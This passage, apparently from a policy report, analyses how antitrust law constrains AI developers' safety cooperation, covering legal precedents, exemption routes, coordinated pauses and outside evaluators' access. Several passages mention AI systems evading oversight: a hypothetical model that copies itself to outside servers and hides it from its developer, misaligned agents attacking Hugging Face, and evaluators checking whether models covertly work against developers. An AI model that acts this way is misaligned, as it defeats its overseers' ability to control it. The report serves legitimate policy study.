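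An association can also be liable when one volunteer misuses its authority, as in *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982). An official at the leading manufacturer of boiler safety devices was vice-chairman of the society's committee that interpreted the boiler code. Hydrolevel, a small competitor, had won an important customer with a device that included a time delay. The official and the committee's chairman both worked on a question to the society about such devices, and the chairman then wrote the answer, which treated the delay as unsafe. The manufacturer's sales staff showed the answer to customers.

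The society argued that it had not approved the scheme or gained from it. The Supreme Court held it liable anyway, because the chairman had appeared to speak with its authority. If societies could escape liability by not knowing what their volunteers did, they would have a reason not to supervise them. But the Court noted that the case did not involve an honest interpretation reasonably supported by health or safety concerns.

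An employee of one AI developer might grade a jailbreak of a rival's model as "critical", and the employer's sales team might then send the grade to the rival's customers. Even if the grade were right, the association would struggle to defend the process. An independent grading panel and a quick appeal would protect both the rival and the association.

### What two groups of car makers did

In January 1969 the US Justice Department sued the Automobile Manufacturers Association, General Motors, Ford, Chrysler and American Motors. It alleged that they had conspired since 1953 to avoid competing over pollution controls. They had shared patents without charging royalties and had allegedly agreed to install new devices only on common dates. Because they shared patents, no company could gain much of a lead by inventing a cleaner car.

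The companies denied wrongdoing and settled through a consent decree, which a court can enforce. The decree forbade them to conspire to hold back pollution controls or to agree on uniform installation dates. It also restricted their exchange of confidential technical information and required them to license certain patents royalty-free. Each company could still do its own research and install a device as soon as it was ready. Because the case never went to trial, the decree shows what the government was willing to challenge and does not bind other industries.

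The European Commission reached a formal finding in a similar case in July 2021. Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group held regular technical meetings about systems that clean diesel exhaust by injecting a liquid called AdBlue. Between 2009 and 2014 they agreed on the size of AdBlue tanks and how far a car should travel between refills. The Commission found that they had avoided competing to clean exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology.

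The Commission treated this as a restriction by object and fined BMW and Volkswagen about €875 million in total. Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel. It was the Commission's first cartel decision based solely on restricting technical development, with no allegation of price-fixing or market-sharing.

The Commission also told the companies that it had no concerns about them standardising the opening for refilling AdBlue, discussing quality standards for the liquid, or jointly developing a software platform for dosing it. An AI association could likewise agree on a reporting format or build a common test tool.

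Both groups of car makers were accused of withholding a public benefit, while AI developers who slowed down for safety would be trying to provide one. That difference would help the developers with public opinion and perhaps under the European exception, but their agreement would still limit what competitors developed and when. A common safety standard could also repeat the European car makers' mistake if members promised not to exceed it.

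### From the safest agreements to the riskiest

The ranking below is an inference from these cases and two recent legal analyses. It assumes the members include most of the leading developers.

| Conduct | Legal risk | Facts most likely to decide it |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing a vulnerability | Low | Whether the notice contains only the technical detail needed for a repair |
| Using a common test | Low | Who designs the test, and who sees results for unreleased models |
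| Publishing a voluntary standard | Low to moderate | Who votes, and whether members may depart from it |
| Sharing a blocklist | Moderate | Whether each company checks the evidence and decides alone |
| Jointly refusing a class of customers | High | Whether those customers have another supplier, and whether narrower checks would work |
| Agreeing release dates | Very high | Whether companies or the law set the date |
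| Agreeing to slow capability research | Highest | Whether a law requires the slowdown |

A developer that shares a jailbreak helps others fix their products and reveals little about its own business. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* lists technical threats, weaknesses and defensive methods among the easier subjects for cooperation. Sharing the jailbreak becomes legally riskier if the developer adds that it will postpone its next model until March to fix the flaw, because competitors could plan their own launches around the delay.

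Reports about dangerous capabilities need more care than reports about jailbreaks. If a developer tells its rivals that an unreleased model can design a virus, they also learn how advanced the model is. An independent tester could instead describe the hazard and a suitable precaution to the rivals, while withholding the model's name and release schedule. If the danger is urgent, the developer can share more, but only with the people who need to act on it.

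A common test carries little risk if it measures something real and each company decides what to do with the result. The test should not give an unnecessary advantage to one company's design, for example by requiring a feature that only closed models can have when another safeguard would work as well. Members should also get their own scores first, because if they can all see one another's results for unfinished models, they can use the test to monitor competitors' progress.

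The European guidelines are a useful model for a voluntary standard. Under them, a standards agreement is normally lawful if anyone affected can take part, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to comply, and companies can obtain the standard on fair terms. An association that makes its standard compulsory for members loses part of this protection, although its agreement may still be lawful. A common minimum that members may exceed carries less risk, especially if members can reach the same level of safety in different ways.

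Sharing a blocklist is easier to defend when members exchange evidence and each decide whom to ban than when they promise to ban everyone on it. The law would treat a list of people planning attacks differently from a list of customers who had complained about prices or switched to a rival.

A shared blocklist is legally riskier when it covers distillation, because the people on it may be competitors. In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), dress designers jointly refused to sell to shops that stocked copies of their designs. The Supreme Court ruled the boycott illegal even though the designers said they were protecting themselves from piracy. Each AI developer can enforce its own terms of service, but developers that collectively cut off a suspected copier could face the same objection.

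Jointly refusing a class of customers goes further, because members decide the outcome before reviewing individual cases. Suppose the leading developers agree never to offer advanced security tools to independent researchers. The researchers would have few comparable alternatives, and a court would ask why identity checks or closer monitoring would not have been enough. If members instead shared a method for verifying applicants but decided separately whom to accept, a qualified researcher could still get access from one of them. A company does not need an agreement with its rivals to refuse customers when sanctions or export controls require it.

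Agreeing on release dates directly restricts when customers can buy competing products. Coordinating the date for publishing a vulnerability is common and much easier to justify, because it keeps attackers from learning about the vulnerability before the repairs are ready. That date should apply to the security notice and the repair, without delaying unrelated products. If a statute requires every frontier model to undergo a 30-day review, each developer can comply separately.

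Informal government support protects companies much less than a legal requirement does. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about their arrangement to raise prices, but the Supreme Court ruled that officials' tacit approval gave the companies no immunity. AI developers that delayed their launches together at the White House's request would therefore risk antitrust liability unless a law authorised the arrangement.

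An agreement to slow capability research carries the highest risk because it can reduce both current competition and the products people can buy later. Holland & Knight contrast a joint promise to slow development with an agreement to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. The second arrangement adds research without directly limiting anyone's product. It could still raise competition concerns if the companies used the joint work as a reason to abandon better safety research of their own.

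Developers can argue against outright condemnation, because a court might hesitate to apply a rule designed for ordinary cartels to a new kind of safety agreement, especially one that only paused a dangerous experiment. Even under the rule of reason, though, *Professional Engineers* would make it difficult to count the safety benefit in the agreement's favor. A narrow pause in one type of experiment would have a better chance than a general slowdown, but no precedent makes either legally safe.

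### Practical precautions

The association should give sensitive data to an independent holder, such as an outside tester or staff who do not work for any member. The holder can compare results and tell each company only what it needs to know. If an unusual score would reveal which company's model it came from, the holder should describe the weakness without giving the score.

A competition lawyer should review the agenda, attend meetings where rivals discuss sensitive subjects, and stop the discussion if it turns to business plans. Under European law, a company that stays silent when others make an unlawful agreement may be treated as having joined it. Its representative should object openly, leave if the discussion continues, and make sure the minutes record both. The same rules must apply to private chats and dinners after the meeting.

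Members should not discuss prices, costs, customer contracts, training budgets, product plans or release dates unless counsel has approved a specific and necessary exchange. Sending engineers instead of sales managers helps, but the European car makers made their unlawful agreement in technical meetings. Engineers, as much as executives, need training in what they may not discuss.

The association should publish objective membership criteria, explain its refusals and allow appeals. Some criteria can be strict, since a company that cannot keep a working jailbreak secure should not receive one. Failure to pay is a weaker reason to exclude a company from urgent warnings. The Frontier Model Forum requires members to fund it for at least three years, a requirement that would be easier to defend if non-members could still receive the information they needed to protect their systems.

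After exchanging information, each company must decide alone what to do. Two developers can read the same report and both delay their models without breaking the law. They risk breaking it if they discuss the delay first and one offers to wait provided the other does too.

When members and the association make a decision, they should record the danger, why the information or restriction was necessary, and which less restrictive options they rejected. This record would help an American court consider alternatives and a European authority decide whether a restriction was indispensable. The reasons have to be genuine, because a careful memo will not help much if an internal message describes the same rule as a way to keep out cheaper competitors.

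Mondaq recommends several of the same precautions, including keeping the purpose narrow, limiting exchanges of sensitive information and checking for effects on excluded companies. These precautions reduce the risk from legitimate cooperation, but they do not make an agreement on release dates lawful, and neither does having a lawyer at the meeting.

### Existing guidance and its status

US developers have several official protections and guides for safety cooperation, but each covers only part of what an association might do.

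| Document or law | What it offers | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 statement on sharing cybersecurity information | The Justice Department and FTC's view that properly designed sharing is unlikely to raise antitrust concerns | Apparently still in effect |
| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 | A statutory antitrust exemption for sharing certain cyber threat information | Extended to 11 December 2026, with a longer extension before Congress in November |
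| 2000 guidelines on collaboration among competitors | A general explanation of how the agencies judged joint projects | Withdrawn in December 2024, with new guidance under consideration |
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Rule-of-reason treatment and lower damages for some joint research and standards work | In force, but with limited coverage |

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department, which both enforce antitrust law, issued the 2014 statement together. It covers technical information such as signs of an attack and ways to defend against it. According to Mondaq, Stanley Woodward, who heads the department's Antitrust Division, alluded to the statement when he discussed AI safety cooperation in September 2026. The Indian Express reported that several experts also cited it during that month's dispute over an antitrust waiver.

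The statement is a good guide to sharing information about a software flaw or a stolen password. Its coverage of a jailbreak that produces instructions for a biological weapon is less clear, because the danger is not necessarily to a computer system. It also does not settle whether companies may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. Courts may find it persuasive, but it does not bind them or prevent private lawsuits.

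The 2015 Act gives stronger protection because Congress wrote an antitrust exemption into law. Private companies may exchange "cyber threat indicators" and defensive measures for cybersecurity purposes, and help one another prevent, investigate or reduce cyber threats. The exemption does not cover price-fixing, market allocation, boycotts, or exchanges of customer lists or future competitive plans. It could therefore cover sharing an attacker's server name, but it would not authorise members to refuse service to the attacker collectively. A jailbreak might qualify if it helped someone break into computers, but probably not if it exposed only biological knowledge.

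Congress has repeatedly left this protection close to expiry. Mayer Brown (2025) listed the antitrust provision among the protections companies lost when the Act lapsed on 30 September 2025. The Congressional Research Service (CRS) noted that Congress revived the Act until 30 January 2026. Congress then extended it through September, and Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Through September 2026* reports that this extension left the Act's substance unchanged. In September, Congress extended the Act again, to 11 December. Alger (2026), in *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Temporarily Extended*, quotes a security executive who said that some organisations had stopped sharing completely during the 2025 lapse.

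The House has passed a defence bill that would extend the Act through 2035. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that 35 business associations urged Congress on 1 November to keep the extension in the final bill. At that point the Senate had not begun floor debate on its own version. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible for the Act, wants any long-term renewal to include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Before relying on the Act after 11 December, members should confirm that Congress has renewed it. If it lapses again, companies will lose the explicit exemption, though sharing will not automatically become illegal.

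The broader guidelines from 2000 explained how the agencies assessed joint research, information exchange and other cooperation between competitors. The agencies withdrew them in December 2024, saying they were no longer reliable, according to *DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input on New Competitor Collaboration Guidance*. American Action Forum's *AI, Algorithmic Pricing, and Information Exchanges* notes that the agencies told companies to consult the statutes and court decisions instead. The withdrawal did not change the law, but it made legal advice more important, especially for small companies that had relied on the guidelines' examples.

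In February 2026 the FTC and the Justice Department asked the public what new guidance should contain, with comments due by 24 April. The agencies were still working on an update in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). In September the Justice Department was reportedly considering guidance on AI safety as well. Most experts in the Chamber's November survey still wanted some form of guidance.

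In the meantime, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act offers some protection, which Holland & Knight describe as partial. It requires courts to judge qualifying joint research under the rule of reason, and it limits damages to actual losses if the participants notify the authorities. It also covers some standards organisations, though not every company that takes part in their work. A joint laboratory that developed better safeguards might qualify, but the Act generally does not protect agreements that restrict a participant's other research, so it would be of little use for a slowdown.

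An association can also ask the government about a specific plan. The Justice Department can state in a business review letter whether it currently intends to challenge the plan, and the FTC can issue an advisory opinion. Woodward said that any frontier developer with a concern would get a meeting. The best first submission would be a narrow plan, such as a channel for urgent vulnerability reports with an independent operator and no joint decisions about customers or releases. A favourable letter would reduce the risk of a federal case, but it would not bind state attorneys general, private plaintiffs or the European Commission.

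## Deciding whether to seek an antitrust exemption

In September 2026 the leading AI companies disagreed in public about whether they needed an antitrust exemption to cooperate on safety, but they were often talking about different kinds of cooperation. An association that only shares warnings and tests can probably get enough legal cover from existing agencies. If its members want to delay their models together, they need Congress to act, and a law requiring the delay would work better than one that merely allowed it.

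### What Dario Amodei asked for

The dispute began on 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive called on developers to improve their models more slowly. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents could do. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger, if developers spent it on alignment research. By "pacing" he meant that companies would take enough time to make each model safe and let outsiders confirm it, not that they would halt training.

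His plan had three steps. First, each developer would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, which Anthropic promised to do regardless of what its rivals did. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

The second step raises the antitrust problem because it requires competitors to agree. Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging". He wrote that the government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as quoted by The Indian Express. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) quotes another passage, in which he said it would help if the government mediated these discussions or at least enabled them.

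A waiver that covers only conversations would allow only part of this step. Holland & Knight report that Amodei also suggested limiting the computing power used in training, how companies structure their training runs, and the use of AI to improve AI. Under such a waiver, companies could lawfully discuss these limits but could still break the law by agreeing to them.

### The replies

Sam Altman of OpenAI said two days later that his company did not intend to wait for an exemption or new legislation. On 15 September Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said that the company had already been working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks and needed no waiver to do so. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, which summarises a Bloomberg report, the talks appeared to concern safety cooperation rather than a broader agreement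 to slow development. Lehane compared the talks to safety work in the airline industry, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. The comparison supports sharing information but not agreeing on pace, since airlines can learn from one another's near misses without agreeing on how many flights to run.

On the same day, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. He thought the combination would protect established companies from new competitors. Aidan Gomez of Cohere objected that a small group of companies with shared commercial interests should not write the rules behind an antitrust waiver. David Sacks accused the companies of wanting to "form a cartel".

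These critics were mainly worried about who would benefit from an exemption. Their objections apply much more to joint control over the pace of development than to sharing a warning about a jailbreak. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's Antitrust Division under President Biden, said that legitimate safety collaboration needs no exemption because antitrust law does not forbid it, and that companies can make safe products without coordinating, according to Mondaq. Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, argued that existing laws already deal with dangerous and defective products.

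Lehane and Kanter therefore answered the easier question and did not explain how rivals could lawfully agree to slow down. On 17 September Stanley Woodward, the Justice Department's antitrust chief, said no company had approached his office. Amodei had described his waiver as narrow, but according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026), AI companies had by 7 October approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown.

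Lawmakers as well as regulators resisted the request for an antitrust exemption, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) dismissed the request as "a ruse" and proposed a way to structure safety talks without an exemption.

### The first lawsuit

On 18 September, before the government had decided, four consumers filed a class action, *Buist v. Anthropic*, in a federal court in California. They accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). They want triple damages and an injunction.

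The complaint relies on press reports and executives' public statements and contains no leaked emails or minutes. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' endorsements as acceptance. They cite his request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking an antitrust risk, and Altman's refusal to wait as evidence of intent. They do not claim that the safety concerns are fake.

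To win, the plaintiffs will have to show that the companies made a commitment to one another. Executives can endorse the same idea without making such a commitment. Even so, the case shows that it is risky to ask publicly for an exemption and then go ahead without one, so an association that asks for an exemption should wait for the answer before acting.

### Seven routes compared

Miller writes in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. The existing routes differ in how much protection they give and how closely the government supervises the joint work. The speeds in this table are estimates.

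| Route | Speed | What it could cover | Legal protection | Risk of abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special cover | Immediate | Cooperation that is already lawful | Ordinary defences only | Members use "safety" as cover for business talks |
| Justice Department business review letter | Weeks to months | One described plan | The department's current intention not to sue | Applicants leave out awkward facts |
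| FTC advisory opinion | Months | One described plan | Limited protection from an FTC case | The same |
| New agency guidelines | Months to years | General types of conduct | None that binds a court | Companies stretch a favourable example |
| Research and standards statutes | Notice within 90 days | Joint research and some standards work | Rule of reason and single damages | A venture hides an unrelated restriction |
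| Defense Production Act agreement | Months, once the president acts | Actions under an approved agreement | A defence to federal and state antitrust claims | The president favours some companies or makes unrelated demands |
| New statute | Months to years | Whatever Congress specifies | As much as Congress chooses | Incumbents lobby for broad wording |

An association can start ordinary vulnerability sharing without special antitrust protection, taking the precautions described earlier. The other routes become useful when members want to exchange more sensitive information or their lawyers disagree about the risk.

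### Letters, opinions and guidelines

A business review letter covers only the Justice Department's current intentions, so the department can change its mind. But according to its rules, it has never brought a criminal case over conduct it had cleared after full and honest disclosure. The letter and the request normally become public, so members would have to describe their security arrangements without helping an attacker.

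The closest precedent is from 2000, when the Justice Department cleared an Electric Power Research Institute plan for energy companies to share information about cyber threats. The government can also move quickly when it wants to. In March 2020 the department and the FTC promised to answer requests about pandemic projects within seven days of receiving all the information they needed. They could make a similar promise for urgent AI risks without waiting for Congress.

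A letter is less reliable when the department's leadership keeps changing. In April 2026, its acting antitrust chief, Omeed Assefi, said he was open to "creative solutions" but was watching for unlawful collaboration, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). Assefi left in June. Skadden's *Quarterly Antitrust Agenda* (2026) reports that Woodward was running the division temporarily in late November, while the president's nominee, Adam Candeub, awaited a Senate vote. The next chief could take a different view of a plan that Woodward approved.

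The FTC's commissioners can issue an advisory opinion themselves when a question is new or especially important, or leave it to their staff. If the commissioners later withdraw their own opinion, the FTC will not sue a company that relied on it in good faith and promptly stopped the conduct. A staff opinion gives less protection because it does not bind the commissioners. Given Ferguson's remarks, the Justice Department looks like the better place to apply first.

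New guidelines would help companies that cannot afford to seek advice on every project. In September, the Justice Department was considering an update that would extend the 2014 cybersecurity statement to AI threats. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, had already asked the agencies for more certainty about shared safety tests and standards. The International Center for Law & Economics argued that much of the harm from legal uncertainty is invisible because companies abandon projects before anyone can challenge them.

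There is some reason to think this happens in AI, but no proof. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, suggested that OpenAI and Anthropic might have tested only released models in 2025 because they feared regulators' attention. They could equally have wanted to protect their secrets from each other.

Guidelines could also fail to cover the leading developers. According to AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel*, the International Center for Law & Economics recommended a 25% market-share threshold for research collaborations. The threshold would give small companies a clear rule, but an association of most leading developers would probably exceed it.

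None of these routes would stop private plaintiffs such as those in *Buist* from suing. State attorneys general can seek triple damages for their residents under federal law and can also use their own states' antitrust laws.

Plaintiffs who accuse companies of conspiring to delay a technology do not always succeed. A federal court recently dismissed Michigan's claim that oil companies had conspired since 1979 to delay renewable energy. Skadden reports that the court found most of the alleged harms too indirect and saw too little legal support for the state's theories about lost innovation and product variety. Plaintiffs who sue over an AI slowdown may also struggle to prove what a delayed model would have been worth to them. But people who pay AI companies for their models could claim a more direct harm than Michigan did. Even a weak claim can take a company years and a great deal of money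 to defeat.

### Statutes that already reduce the risk

To limit damages under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, companies in a research venture must notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission within 90 days of signing their agreement. The limit covers only the conduct described in the notice, but it also applies to similar claims under state law.

**Illustration, with invented numbers.** Suppose a joint safety laboratory breaks antitrust law and costs customers $60 million:

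ordinary damages = $60 million × 3 = $180 million

damages after a valid notice = $60 million

The companies still lose the case and may have to pay the plaintiffs' legal fees. A court can also order them to stop the conduct at issue. If the defendant were a standards body, its member companies would not share its protection, so plaintiffs could still claim $180 million from them.

The Defense Production Act offers much stronger protection. Thomas suggested using it to sponsor an agreement among developers until Congress acts. The president must first find that there may be a direct threat to national defence, a term the Act defines broadly enough to include protecting critical infrastructure. Companies then negotiate an agreement with federal officials, who chair the meetings and keep a transcript. The Attorney General must consult the FTC's chair and find that no arrangement less harmful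 to competition would achieve the purpose.

A company that acts within an approved agreement has a defence against federal and state antitrust claims, but it must prove that it qualifies. The defence fails if the company acted in order to break antitrust law. The agreement would not bind a developer that refused to join, and the defence would not cover private side agreements.

The government has used this procedure to increase supplies. In 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency set up an agreement on medical equipment less than five months after the president delegated the power to do so in late March. An agreement to delay AI models would restrict supply. That would be a new use of the Act, and opponents would probably challenge it. Cooperation on defending hospitals or power companies from AI-assisted attacks would fit the Act much better.

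### A bill for sharing information

Congress may create an antitrust exemption, but probably not one that covers an agreement to slow AI development. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, have proposed a narrow exemption that would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese companies' attempts to extract data. Asianet Newsable, citing Bloomberg, reported that the proposal had become part of an annual defence bill.

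The reported proposal would fill the gap that the 2015 cybersecurity law leaves for biological threats. It would also protect the kind of cooperation that already carries the least risk, but it would not let companies agree on when to train or release a model.

Congress sometimes favours particular groups. In late September the Senate voted 77 to 22 for an antitrust exemption for college sports, according to Skadden. AI companies have no comparable support for a broad exemption, and they are asking for one while the public is already worried about their power.

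### What the Chamber's experts said

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a group of antitrust experts how the law should treat rivals who agree that safety requires them to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. The experts could answer that existing principles were enough or that companies needed an exemption or guidance.

The Chamber published selected answers on 17 November without saying how many replies it received. Six of the seven respondents it quotes reject an exemption, and four of those six see value in guidance. The seventh would accept either. The Chamber also wrote in its summary that most respondents opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance could be useful.

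Several experts had less trust in Congress than in the companies. One expected a single statutory rule to produce an incoherent result. Another thought changing technology would soon make a statute obsolete, whereas an agency can amend or withdraw guidance more easily. A third pointed out that industries have long used safety as an excuse for anticompetitive standards. One of the experts who favoured a business review letter still doubted whether today's agencies would handle the matter well.

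These answers are evidence of how specialists think, but they don't show that a joint slowdown would be lawful. Holland & Knight warn that a court might not apply the rule of reason if it classifies the slowdown as a simple restriction on output. The agencies could explain their view in guidance, but only a court or Congress could settle the question.

### Whether an exemption for delays could be narrow

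*Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes a scheme that helps show what such an exemption would have to cover. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities and pause certain work when a model fails. Other developers would learn of the failure and pause related work too. Everyone would resume after putting adequate precautions in place.

They described four versions and identified antitrust law as a major obstacle. The last column below is an inference from the cases discussed earlier.

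| Version | Why developers pause | Antitrust position in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Public pressure | Each developer responds to the public | Low risk if each really decides alone |
| Collective agreement | Developers have promised one another to pause | Very high risk without an exemption |
| Shared auditor | Developers have agreed to pause if the auditor reports a failure | Still high, because the auditor applies an agreement among rivals |
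| Legal requirement | The law orders them to pause | No private agreement needed |

Lawfare quotes Anthropic's view that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. But Lawfare also points out that terms this precise could make the pause look to a court like a detailed agreement among competitors about when to bring products to market. A vague promise would be harder to prove in court but would do little for safety.

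An exemption could resolve this conflict by making precision a condition of protection. For example, Congress could protect a joint pause only under these terms:

- A government office or independent tester declares that a specified danger exists, and the developers have no vote.
- The pause covers one named type of training or release.
- It ends after 60 days unless a government agency publishes reasons for renewing it.
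- Members may not punish a company that refuses to join.
- Ordinary antitrust law still applies to prices, customers and unrelated products.

The law would also have to override state antitrust law for the same conduct, or state attorneys general could challenge in court a pause that Congress had allowed.

Suppose a tester finds that a new training method has produced a model that copies itself to outside servers and hides this from its developer. Under these terms, members could all stop using the method for 60 days while they looked for the cause. They could keep selling existing models and training new ones with other methods. A judge could check whether the tester had made the finding and whether the companies had stayed within the limits of the pause.

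The same terms would not work for a general promise to slow down until safety research catches up. Nobody can yet measure whether it has caught up, so the slowdown would have no clear end. Companies could also find reasons to extend it whenever a new competitor was about to overtake them.

Even a short pause would help some members more than others. A company that had just released a model could keep selling it while its rivals waited, so it would have a reason to press for a finding of danger. An independent tester would reduce this problem but could not eliminate it. Developers outside the agreement could also use the time to catch up, and the danger would remain if they used the same training method.

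A legal requirement deals with more of these problems. In September, Amodei wrote that regulation would be the most effective way to pace development because it would cover companies unwilling to cooperate (quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*). Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators. Its pacing measures would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.

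Developers could lobby for such a law together and then comply with it separately, so they would need no exemption. The main argument for an exemption is that it could be more flexible, since developers might need to act within days on a danger that lawmakers had not anticipated. Congress could get the same flexibility by letting an agency order a short emergency pause for every developer, subject to quick court review. This would give the government more power, which critics of the Fable 5 export controls have good reason to fear, but the courts could check that power, and the companies would not decide when to stop competing.

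In September, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would require developers of advanced AI to adopt safeguards and would give the federal government a role in testing. An association that wants legal authority for delays would do better to support an emergency power in a bill like this than to ask for a separate antitrust exemption.

The difference between permitting conduct and requiring it also matters in Europe. In the 1988 *Wood Pulp* case, American exporters relied on a US law that exempted export cartels from antitrust rules. The European Court of Justice rejected their argument because the law allowed the cartels but did not require them. The same reasoning would apply to developers that relied on a US exemption for a joint pause, if the pause affected customers in Europe. Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, said in September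 that she would invite the leading developers to discuss how the EU could support their efforts to pace frontier development, according to Fladgate. This political invitation gave them no protection from EU competition law.

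## Making members keep the rules

A developer that supports a safety rule can still break it when the rule delays a product that rivals are about to match. An association can catch some breaches with audits and outside evaluators, but it has few ways to punish them. The best-known success is among US nuclear operators, whose industry body had the backing of a regulator and an insurer. AI developers have promised to accept audits, and some have given evaluators access, but they still decide most of the terms of these checks.

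### Why a member breaks a rule it supports

Suppose all members agree to test new models for 30 days before release. Each would rather have everyone test than nobody, but each would gain most by releasing early while the others tested. Thomas points out that a cautious company may lose investors as well as customers, and it needs their money to train the next model.

A member may also break the rule because it suspects that others are breaking it. If a rival has quietly shortened its tests, a company that keeps its promise loses sales and may not make anyone much safer. Members need evidence that the others are complying, which penalties alone don't provide. Regular checks can provide it, so they can prevent some breaches even when nobody pays a fine.

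Members sometimes break the rules without deciding to cheat. The executive who signed the agreement may not be responsible for the launch date, and a team under pressure to meet it can persuade itself that a test of last month's version also covers this month's.

**Illustration, with invented numbers.** A developer gains $300 million by skipping the 30-day test. The association detects half of such breaches, and the developer keeps the gain whether or not it is caught. The sanction deters only if its expected cost is at least as large as the gain:

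0.5 × sanction ≥ $300 million

sanction ≥ $600 million

If the association merely took back the $300 million, the developer would still expect to make $150 million from cheating, because half the time it would lose nothing. Better detection reduces the sanction needed:

| Chance of detection | Smallest sanction that deters |
|---|---|
| 10% | $3 billion |
| 50% | $600 million |
| 90% | About $333 million |
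| 100% | $300 million |

If the association can only expel the developer, the penalty is the loss of warnings and shared tests worth $20 million a year. At a discount rate of 10% a year, those benefits are worth $200 million today. With a 50% chance of detection, the expected cost of expulsion is $100 million, a third of the gain from breaking the rules. Even if detection were certain, the $200 million loss would be less than the gain.

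For expulsion to deter this breach, membership would have to be worth $60 million a year to each company, twenty times the Frontier Model Forum's income in 2025. Members may get far more value from one another's findings than they pay in fees, but membership is probably not worth $60 million, since an expelled company stops paying fees and can still read whatever the others publish. The remaining members also lose the expelled company's findings, which gives them a reason to forgive a breach. Expulsion is a stronger threat at FINRA, where an expelled broker loses its business.

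The association can choose rules that are easier to check. If members must give a model to an outside tester 30 days before release, anyone who knows the handover and release dates can see whether a member complied. A rule that requires "adequate" internal testing is much harder to enforce, because a careless test and a careful one can produce the same report.

### What an audit needs, and what evaluators have been given

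An auditor checks a company's records against a rule at set times. The rule has to be precise enough for the auditor to tell whether the company has broken it, and the company must not be able to edit the records afterwards. The auditor also needs the right to publish a bad result without losing the next contract. An embedded evaluator works inside the company for longer and can watch staff make decisions, including ones that leave no record.

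In September 2026, Dario Amodei promised outside evaluators employee-like access to Anthropic, and Sam Altman then promised that OpenAI would match it. Both companies have since started programmes, but only Anthropic's comes close to what they promised, and so far only for one evaluator.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had started giving this access to a team from METR. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that the team has six members, with company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can remove narrowly defined kinds of information, and METR can publicly dispute the removals. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages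 staff to share information with the team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom than METR. The company is creating three tiers of access, and only METR is in the top one. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, is in the lowest tier and needs permission to publish.

OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research will look for signs that models covertly work against their developers. METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model through rewards. Transluce will check the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will study the models' internal workings, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

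| | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's first assessments |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Under way since October, no published end date | Four months for Apollo, six weeks for Transluce |
| Subject | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | A separate, agreed question for each assessor |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Apollo and Transluce may speak to staff OpenAI has approved |
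| Publication | No veto, with narrow redactions that METR can dispute | OpenAI may request redactions; Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Internal Slack messages, and material OpenAI withholds from Apollo for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons |

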